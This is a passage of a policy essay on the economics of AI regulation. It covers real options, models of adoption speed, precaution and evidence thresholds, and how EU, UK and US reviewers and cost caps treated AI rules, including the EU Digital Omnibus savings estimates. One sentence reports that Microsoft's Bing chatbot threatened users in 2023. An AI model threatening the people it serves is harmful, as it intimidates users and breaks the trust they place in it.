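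Irreversible harm raises the value of acting early, but compliance costs that companies cannot recover are a reason to wait. For example, a rule may require specialised equipment that companies cannot resell. A rule is easier to try out if companies can stop following it next year at little cost.

Climate economists have studied the same choice between acting early and waiting to learn more. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when researchers learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Under realistic climate assumptions, studies usually find that the risk of irreversible damage outweighs the benefit of waiting. That finding does not carry over directly to AI, because nobody has comparable measurements of how quickly AI harms become permanent.

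AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses real options analysis to argue against passing AI bills too soon, because legislators can wait to see where problems arise. The argument is good when harms are visible and reversible. It is weaker for an AI tool that rejects people without telling them why, because a legislator could wait for years without seeing the problem.

### What "test and learn" would need

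*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that not every step-by-step decision is a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end. The UK's 2023 plan to start with light measures and learn from them sounds like a real option, but it would have to meet these conditions.

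The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had none of these firmly in place. Any new powers depended on Parliament, and the department set no limit on the harm it would tolerate while waiting and did not say what result would lead to stricter rules. Without a way to measure harm, the government also risked waiting and learning nothing, as in the last row of the table. Carnegie UK called the approach "wait and see" and predicted that harms would be entrenched before regulators had gathered the evidence to act.

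To turn the plan into a real option, Parliament could pass a law that lets ministers impose tests on hiring software without a further Act. Regulators could audit a random sample of the software every year. The law could require ministers to either impose the tests or explain to Parliament why not if more than 5% of the audited programs were unlawfully biased. The law could also end the tests automatically after five years unless ministers renewed them. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but everyone would know in advance what evidence would change the policy.

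Winter and Bullock recommend a similar approach for the most advanced AI. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models and hire experts. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

They also want agencies to be able to update definitions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to change the threshold.

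Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost unlimited money on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the cost. This argument, like others that rest on enormous stakes, could justify nearly any budget. Their individual proposals are easier to defend. They describe the abandoned US reporting rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months. That understates the official estimate of the paperwork, but the burden would still have been small for companies of that size.

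Their plan also depends on governments acting once they have the evidence. A minister with good reports and legal powers may still do nothing if a powerful industry objects. Rules can be equally hard to remove, as Winter and Bullock note, so the option to abandon a rule may be unusable in practice unless the law includes an end date.

### How fast society should adopt AI

Economists have modeled how quickly society should adopt or release AI while people are still learning about the risks. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how that learning happens.

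Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be dangerous, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. In their model, a sector should adopt it only when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, given that no disaster has happened yet. λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is dangerous, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of being stuck with the harmful technology instead of returning to the old one.

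Their example starts μ at 20% and assumes that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors should have adopted it after 20 years and 78% after 40.

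In this model, if the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less than avoiding a permanent disaster. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should speed up with faster growth instead.

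The main reason for such slow adoption is that people learn simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms appear only when people use AI. Its model has two periods, and the more people adopt AI in the first, the more likely regulators are to notice any harm before the second.

Suppose full adoption brings £1 billion of benefits in each period, but does £4 billion of damage if AI is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals the truth and society can then stop, the expected value with a 30% probability of harm is

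(£1 billion − 30% × £4 billion) + 70% × £1 billion = £0.5 billion

Society expects to lose £0.2 billion in the first period but gains more from what it learns. If society cannot reverse adoption, the best choice in the same model is not to adopt. If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 20%, the best choice is to adopt two thirds of the way in the first period. Gans thus agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution. His argument for fast adoption applies to biased software that an employer can switch off, but not to a harm that nobody could survive or undo.

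Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how a regulator should control a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A tax on harm would not deter a developer who expects no harm, because that developer expects to pay no tax. The regulator could charge a tax before release instead, but the right amount would depend on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe.

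One proposal is to release a model in two stages if its risk is uncertain enough. The regulator first limits the release to a small group of users, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The proposal's supporters cite Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 as an example of a company voluntarily limiting a release in this way.

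This method needs a test that can reveal the harm. If an AI model would help one user in a million to commit a terrible crime, a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a user. Specialists who look for dangerous abilities would probably find more. The method also needs a release that regulators can reverse. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. When a release cannot be reversed, the method reduces to allowing it if its expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbidding it otherwise.

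| Model | How people learn about harm | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Adopt slowly, with the most dangerous sectors last |
| Gans | By using AI widely | Adopt quickly if society can stop and harm is not too likely |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By testing on a limited group | Test first, then approve or withdraw |

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing, and recommends limits that regulators adjust as they learn. It concludes in hindsight that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This outcome is relevant evidence, but taking the risk could still have been unwise at the time.

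### When precaution creates risks

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of precaution leads to paralysis, because regulation creates risks too. For example, a ban on medical AI could delay a cure, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before any change would have to forbid both the AI and the ban. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly treats a regulation as a technology with its own benefits and dangers.

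Nuclear power is a common example of regulation causing harm. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation held it back and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the overall danger, since authoritarian countries would continue their research. John McGinnis, a law professor, made a similar point in *Accelerating AI* (2010) and wanted governments to support the development of safe AI instead of trying to prohibit dangerous AI.

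Defenders of precaution reply that catastrophe is a special case because nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. By contrast, a government that pauses AI by mistake can lift the pause and get most of the benefits later, although some people will have died waiting for a cure. Sunstein himself accepted a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown.

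Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. This weakens any argument that treats only the dangers of AI as unlimited. But an assessor can compare specific policies without settling whether AI as a whole makes the world safer. For instance, testing whether a model can help make biological weapons need not stop anyone from using the model to develop vaccines.

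### How much evidence to demand

Many opponents of early regulation say that governments should wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* collects their arguments. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. A group of 17 authors took a more moderate view, asking for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

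These demands have a reasonable basis, because a government that acts on speculation can impose large costs for no benefit. But *Pitfalls* argues that the available evidence is incomplete. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they detect openly hostile language more easily than subtle bias. And past success can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded.

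The paper also compares AI with tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can benefit from calls for more research, but some people who make such calls today may be right, since some AI risks may be smaller than people fear.

Both sides support gathering more evidence. The 17 authors call for incident reporting and monitoring, and *Pitfalls* proposes 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence. It argues that governments should pursue these goals now because companies may not supply the information voluntarily. The two sides disagree mainly about rules that restrict what developers may build or release.

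The evidence a government needs before adopting a rule should depend on the rule's cost and how easily it can be reversed. Requiring developers to report dangerous test results costs little, and legislators can repeal the requirement later. A permanent ban could cost far more, so it should require stronger evidence. Evidence of a danger can also emerge suddenly. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They add that a company could probably have legally released a model this capable to the public without warning.

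## Reviewers, cost caps and which safety measures survive

Reviewers can send a finished assessment back, and in the United States a court can later strike down a rule because the analysis behind it was poor. When EU reviewers examined the AI Act, they questioned its costs much more closely than its unpriced benefits. Governments also set targets for cutting the total cost of regulation, and these targets do not count benefits.

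### What the EU's board asked about the AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines a draft assessment before the commissioners adopt a proposal. The European Commission says the proposal needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations. The Board judges the evidence and leaves the policy to the commissioners. Even after two negative opinions, a vice-president of the Commission can ask the commissioners to go ahead, according to one of the Board's annual reports.

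The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains both of its opinions on the AI Act:

| Subject | Negative opinion, after the December 2020 meeting | Positive opinion, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Unclear how large they are, and whether they would keep small companies out of the market | Still not clearly justified, with no sources |
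| Scope | Options incomplete; bans, high-risk list and duties need better justification | Much improved, no further request |
| Fit with other laws | Unclear, especially for liability | Clarified |
| Benefits to citizens | No request for an estimate | Labelled "not quantifiable", no request for an estimate |

In its negative opinion, the Board also asked what the law would cost public authorities, what effect high costs would have on the market, and whether companies would develop some high-risk AI outside Europe. It did not ask how many people AI was harming or how much of that harm the Act would prevent. The closest it came was asking the Commission to explain "what success would look like" and choose indicators to measure it.

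The Board had good reason to concentrate on costs, because the Commission's figures differed from those in its consultants' study and a reviewer can compare two sets of figures. But the Board could have asked for a rough count, such as how many people apply each year for jobs where software screens the applications. It accepted "not quantifiable" even for safety, although governments routinely put a value on deaths and injuries.

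This gives assessors an incentive to leave out rough figures, because reviewers ask where such figures came from but may not ask about a blank.

### The UK committee and the cost to business

The rules of the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) once included this imbalance. In March 2023 the RPC reviewed the impact assessment for a bill that would have loosened data protection law, partly by requiring fewer records and by clarifying when safeguards apply to important decisions based on profiling. The RPC's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) calls the assessment "fit for purpose". According to a footnote, this rating depended only on the estimate of direct costs to business and the analysis of effects on small businesses.

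The RPC also wrote that the department should say more about the trade-off between looser requirements and privacy. But the department could have ignored privacy and still received the same rating, because its estimate that businesses would save £98.3 million a year was sound.

Under the framework that took effect in September 2023, the RPC's rating also depends on the reasons for acting, the range of options and the case for the preferred one. A department can now fail because it overlooked a better option, so the RPC has a way to object when an assessor has ignored an important unpriced harm.

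A bad rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) doesn't stop a bill. In late 2024 the RPC found the impact assessment for the Employment Rights Bill not fit for purpose, and Parliament still passed the bill in December 2025.

### The White House and the courts

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant draft rules before agencies publish them. It can return a rule for weak analysis or for conflicting with the president's policies. Independent agencies such as the SEC did not have to submit their rules until February 2025, when Trump extended the review to them. The office would therefore now review a new SEC proposal on manipulative trading apps.

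Outside groups can lobby during this review. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This doesn't prove the lobbying caused the changes, since businesses may choose to lobby on rules that are already likely to change.

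After an agency issues a final rule, companies or campaigners can sue. Judges can set a rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes ignoring an important part of the problem. They have done so over poor economic analysis, and not always in favour of less regulation:

- In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products. It said the agency could not use unquantified benefits as a "trump card" to justify any cost, however high.
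- In 2008 another appeals court rejected fuel economy standards as too weak. Officials had counted the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero because estimates of it varied widely. The court replied that the value was "certainly not zero".
- In 2011 a third appeals court struck down an SEC rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects.

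An agency that left the benefits of an AI rule blank could therefore lose to either side. A company could argue that the agency had not justified the costs, and a civil rights group could argue that it had treated discrimination as harmless. The 2008 ruling especially helps the civil rights group, because people typically disagree widely about the size of AI harms.

However, courts mostly review what agencies have done. They can strike down a repeal without a good explanation, which is a risk for officials who want to remove the model cards for hospital software, but they can seldom make an agency finish a rule it has only proposed.

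### Budgets that count only costs

A regulatory budget caps or cuts the total cost of regulation. Under Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, an agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules for repeal. The order also required the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year, minus savings from repeals, to be significantly less than zero. OMB sets the limits for later years. The 1993 order still requires agencies to consider benefits, but they do not count towards the cap.

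Suppose a rule on testing AI costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of harm. To make room for it, the agency repeals old rules that cost $60 million. The budget shows a saving of $10 million a year, regardless of how much harm the old rules prevented. If they prevented none, society is $210 million better off each year. If they prevented $300 million of harm, society is $90 million worse off.

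Better estimates of a rule's benefits do not help it meet such a cap. The agency has to find the same $50 million of savings whether the new rule prevents $200 million of harm or $20 billion. Methods for valuing dignity, autonomy or catastrophe affect only whether the rule is judged worthwhile.

Supporters of these budgets reasonably argue that a company has to follow all the rules at once, while officials assess them one at a time and may miss the total burden. A cap gives officials a reason to look for old rules that cost a lot and achieve little. Once they have repealed those, though, each new protection may require giving up an existing one.

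The order exempts rules on national security, so an agency might be able to regulate AI models that help build weapons without finding ten rules to repeal. It could not use that exemption for a rule on hiring software.

The EU and the UK have narrower targets that mainly cover administrative costs such as paperwork. The European Commission wants to cut these costs by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029, which it expects to save €37.5 billion a year. The UK government has promised a 25% cut by the end of the current Parliament.

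Cutting paperwork does less harm than cutting safety features, but in AI regulation some paperwork is also a safety feature. An inspector checking a hiring tool for bias needs the developer's test results, and documenting them counts as an administrative cost.

### The savings in the Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's target helps explain its largest revision of the AI Act so far. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI as part of a package that changes several digital laws. The Commission said the measures it presented that day could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025)).

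The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the savings from the AI part at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year:

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| Delay the rules for high-risk AI | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs |
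| Move supervision of some AI systems to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
| Simplify documents for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| End registration of certain systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 |

Half to three quarters of the savings come from the first row, and the €1,000 average in that row is a guess. In a Commission survey of companies that had signed up to its voluntary AI Pact, 36% put their yearly cost between zero and €10,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies train their staff anyway. If the true average were €200, the saving would fall to about €45 million.

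Parliament and the Council had added this duty to the AI Act during negotiations, so the 2021 impact assessment did not cover it. It had applied only since February 2025. The European Commission wrote that the duty did not achieve its objective and proposed that governments and the Commission encourage training instead. Its savings table includes the cost of the training but not the mistakes that trained staff would avoid.

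The saving from the delay depends on the same survey. Companies can follow technical standards to show that they meet the rules for high-risk AI, but the standards were late. The Commission asked how much more compliance would cost without them:

| Expected cost increase | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13.3% |
| 20–50% | 26.7% |
| No figure given | 40% |

The Commission reports an average increase of 34%. Its document doesn't show the steps, but this calculation gives the same result:

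(20% × 80) + (13.3% × 65) + (26.7% × 35) + (40% × 0) ≈ 34

The Commission therefore seems to have counted companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57% and the yearly saving would be €113 million to €340 million. Treating missing data as zero made this benefit to business look smaller, as it usually does with benefits to citizens.

The table also lists the saving from the delay as recurring, although it ends when the delay does. A 16-month delay would save about €90 million to €270 million in total at the Commission's rate.

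### How the Commission treated the lost protection

The European Commission acknowledged that postponing the high-risk rules could delay their benefits for fundamental rights. It weighed this against the risk that companies would find the rules impractical or extremely expensive to follow, which would restrict their freedom to conduct a business. It concluded that the delay "appears proportionate".

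The Commission thus counted the cost to companies twice in favour of the delay, once as money and once as a restriction of a right. It mentioned the people who would go without protection in the meantime only in its discussion of rights, and did not estimate how many there would be. It also wrote that the changes would not affect the Act's impact on safety because the requirements would stay the same, but those requirements prevent no injuries until they apply.

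A breakeven calculation would have made the trade-off clearer. If an unfair decision about a job or a loan costs the victim €10,000, the claimed saving of €68 million to €204 million a year equals the harm from 6,800 to 20,400 such decisions. The delay costs more than it saves if the high-risk rules would have prevented more unfair decisions than that each year among the EU's population of about 450 million. The result also depends on how well the rules would have worked without standards, and they may have worked quite badly.

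The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. In its staff document, it calculated savings for the chosen changes but did not compare those changes with alternatives, such as delaying the rules only for small companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other negative effects could outweigh the savings. It also disputes the Commission's description of the changes as technical.

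That description was central to the Commission's defence. It wrote that the amendments adjusted the rules without changing their objectives and would preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. This is convincing for some changes, such as those to the codes that testing bodies use to register. It is less convincing for the duty to train staff, because encouraging companies to train staff is different from requiring them to. *A Digital Omnibus*, a study by Skiotytė for a committee of the European Parliament, also separates administrative simplification from changes to safeguards.

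A better defence of the delay is that, without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and many national authorities were not ready to check compliance. Some companies might have paid for compliance work and then had to redo it. This is a good reason to postpone the rules, but it does not explain why the Commission did not give even a rough estimate of the cost to citizens.

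Other critics thought the Commission had changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 industry was complaining that the EU's wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far.

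### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were available, with a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as lifts start in August 2028, a year later than planned. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act, although the Commission can add requirements for its AI under separate machinery rules, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports.

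Legislators rejected a proposal to end registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Providers must still register these systems, but with less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after sale, although the Commission will issue guidance on monitoring plans instead of a compulsory template.

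The law also bans AI for non-consensual intimate images, as described earlier, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that it has a similar ban for material showing child sexual abuse. Neither ban was among the changes in the Commission's savings document. A law meant to reduce burdens therefore also created new prohibitions, and the Commission had published no estimate of their costs or benefits.

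The EU is still negotiating the companion law on data. Governments agreed on their position in October 2026. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Commission had not carried out a comprehensive impact assessment of that proposal either.

### Skipping the assessment

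The EU has no clear rule on when the Commission may skip an impact assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concerns three other sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farming, which the Commission called urgent and prepared without impact assessments. In the sustainability case, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

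The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that almost anything its leaders chose could qualify. The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act quickly and needed the freedom to do so. That is a fair point about emergencies, but the same freedom lets officials avoid assessments that might embarrass them.

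The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) responds by listing factors that can make a proposal urgent, including "political context". In the most urgent cases, the Commission may publish its analysis up to three months after the proposal. The Commission also promises that more proposals will have an impact assessment and that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will check more of them.

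However, the Board will rate only major proposals. It will give recommendations on "targeted" ones, which do not significantly change a law's objectives. The Commission described the AI omnibus in similar terms, so a similar proposal might get a review but no rating. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor, objects in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission decides which proposals are targeted or urgent, and that the Board cannot review the Commission's claims of urgency.

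### Whether countable duties survive

One might expect cheap duties that are easy to check, such as documentation and disclosure, to survive these pressures better than broad ones. A company can estimate what a form will cost, and an inspector can see whether the company has filled it in. A duty to protect social well-being offers neither advantage. The record gives this idea only partial support:

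| Measure | Cheap or easy to check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU: registration of exempt systems | Yes, about €100 per company | Kept in simpler form |
| EU: environmental and social well-being | No, hard to define | Voluntary from the start |
| EU: requirements for high-risk AI | Partly, but expensive | Postponed |
| EU: ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images | No cost estimate | Added in 2026 |
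| US: reports on powerful models | Yes, 5,000 hours a year in total | Abandoned |
| US: model cards for hospital software | Yes | In force from 2025, removal proposed that year |
| California: bias tests for hiring tools | Fairly easy to check | Removed from the draft |
| California: cybersecurity audits | Expensive, but with a priced benefit | Adopted in reduced form |

The first two rows fit the idea, but the bans do not, because legislators considered the practices unacceptable and added the bans without any published calculation. Few companies would publicly defend a product for making such images, which probably also helped the bans pass.

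The US disclosure rules are counterexamples too, since their modest cost did not protect them from a new administration.

Whether a duty survives may depend more on how many companies it covers than on its cost to each one. The EU's duty to train staff cost an estimated €1,000 per company but accounted for about half or more of the claimed savings, because it applied to so many companies. Removing a duty that costs €1 million per company from 50 developers of advanced AI would save only €50 million. An official who has to meet a target for reducing burdens therefore gains more by cutting small duties on many companies than large duties on a few. This could favour rules against catastrophic risks, which usually cover few developers, over protections against everyday unfairness.

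Eight measures are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they come from well-known disputes rather than a random sample. A researcher could test the idea by listing every duty in a large number of AI proposals and recording its estimated cost, whether its benefit had a price, how many companies it covered and whether it survived. The study would also need to account for changes of government, which decided several of the US cases.

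### Whether assessments change decisions

All this assumes that assessments influence what governments do, but they may mainly justify decisions politicians have already made. If so, leaving a harm without a price does not cause a measure to fail, because officials would have found another argument against it.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board itself has seen signs of this. FleishmanHillard, a consultancy, quotes the Board's finding for 2020 that the options in assessments tended to "focus only on the preferred (political) choice". The Board mainly blamed tight political deadlines. The timing of the AI omnibus also fits this explanation. EU leaders called for simpler digital rules in October 2025, and the Commission published the proposal and its savings estimate together a month later.

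Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, found little evidence that economic analysis had greatly improved US regulation. Claire Dunlop and colleagues (2012), in *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment*, examined 31 cases from the EU and the UK. In some cases officials used the assessment to learn which option worked best, while in others they used it to win a political argument or completed it only because they had to.

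Analysis has also made some rules stricter. *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), a book edited by Richard Morgenstern, describes 12 US environmental rules and reports that analysis helped improve them. The selection may be too favourable, since people who had worked on the rules wrote many of the chapters. But the case of leaded petrol is hard to dismiss. In 1985 the EPA cut the permitted lead content by about 90%, after its analysts showed that the benefits to health and car engines far exceeded the cost. By then the early phase-out had produced the data that regulators lacked when the phase-out began.

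Assessments of AI rules probably matter most when opponents need a figure, as in California, or when politicians have not yet decided. In the UK, a better estimate of harm might have led ministers to consider binding rules for a few companies.

Business groups have the opposite worry, that bad rules pass on the basis of vague benefits. BusinessEurope (2026) wants reviewers to stop unjustified and disproportionate regulation, and complains that the Board finds the same faults in assessments year after year. The worry is legitimate, because companies may end up paying for rules that help nobody.

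The EU's duty to train staff shows how the same lack of evidence can cause both problems. Legislators introduced the duty without an official estimate of its benefits, and the Commission proposed to end it without estimating what people would lose. If legislators had asked at the start how they would measure its effect, for example by comparing errors at companies with and without training, the Commission would have had better grounds for keeping or removing it.

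The Commission now wants Parliament and the Council to assess their own substantial amendments. It says that Parliament once assessed some of its amendments but has stopped, and that the Council never has. Such assessments could prevent another duty from becoming law without an estimate. But the Commission's examples of substantial amendments all extend a law to smaller companies or add compliance costs, reporting duties or public spending, and none removes a protection.
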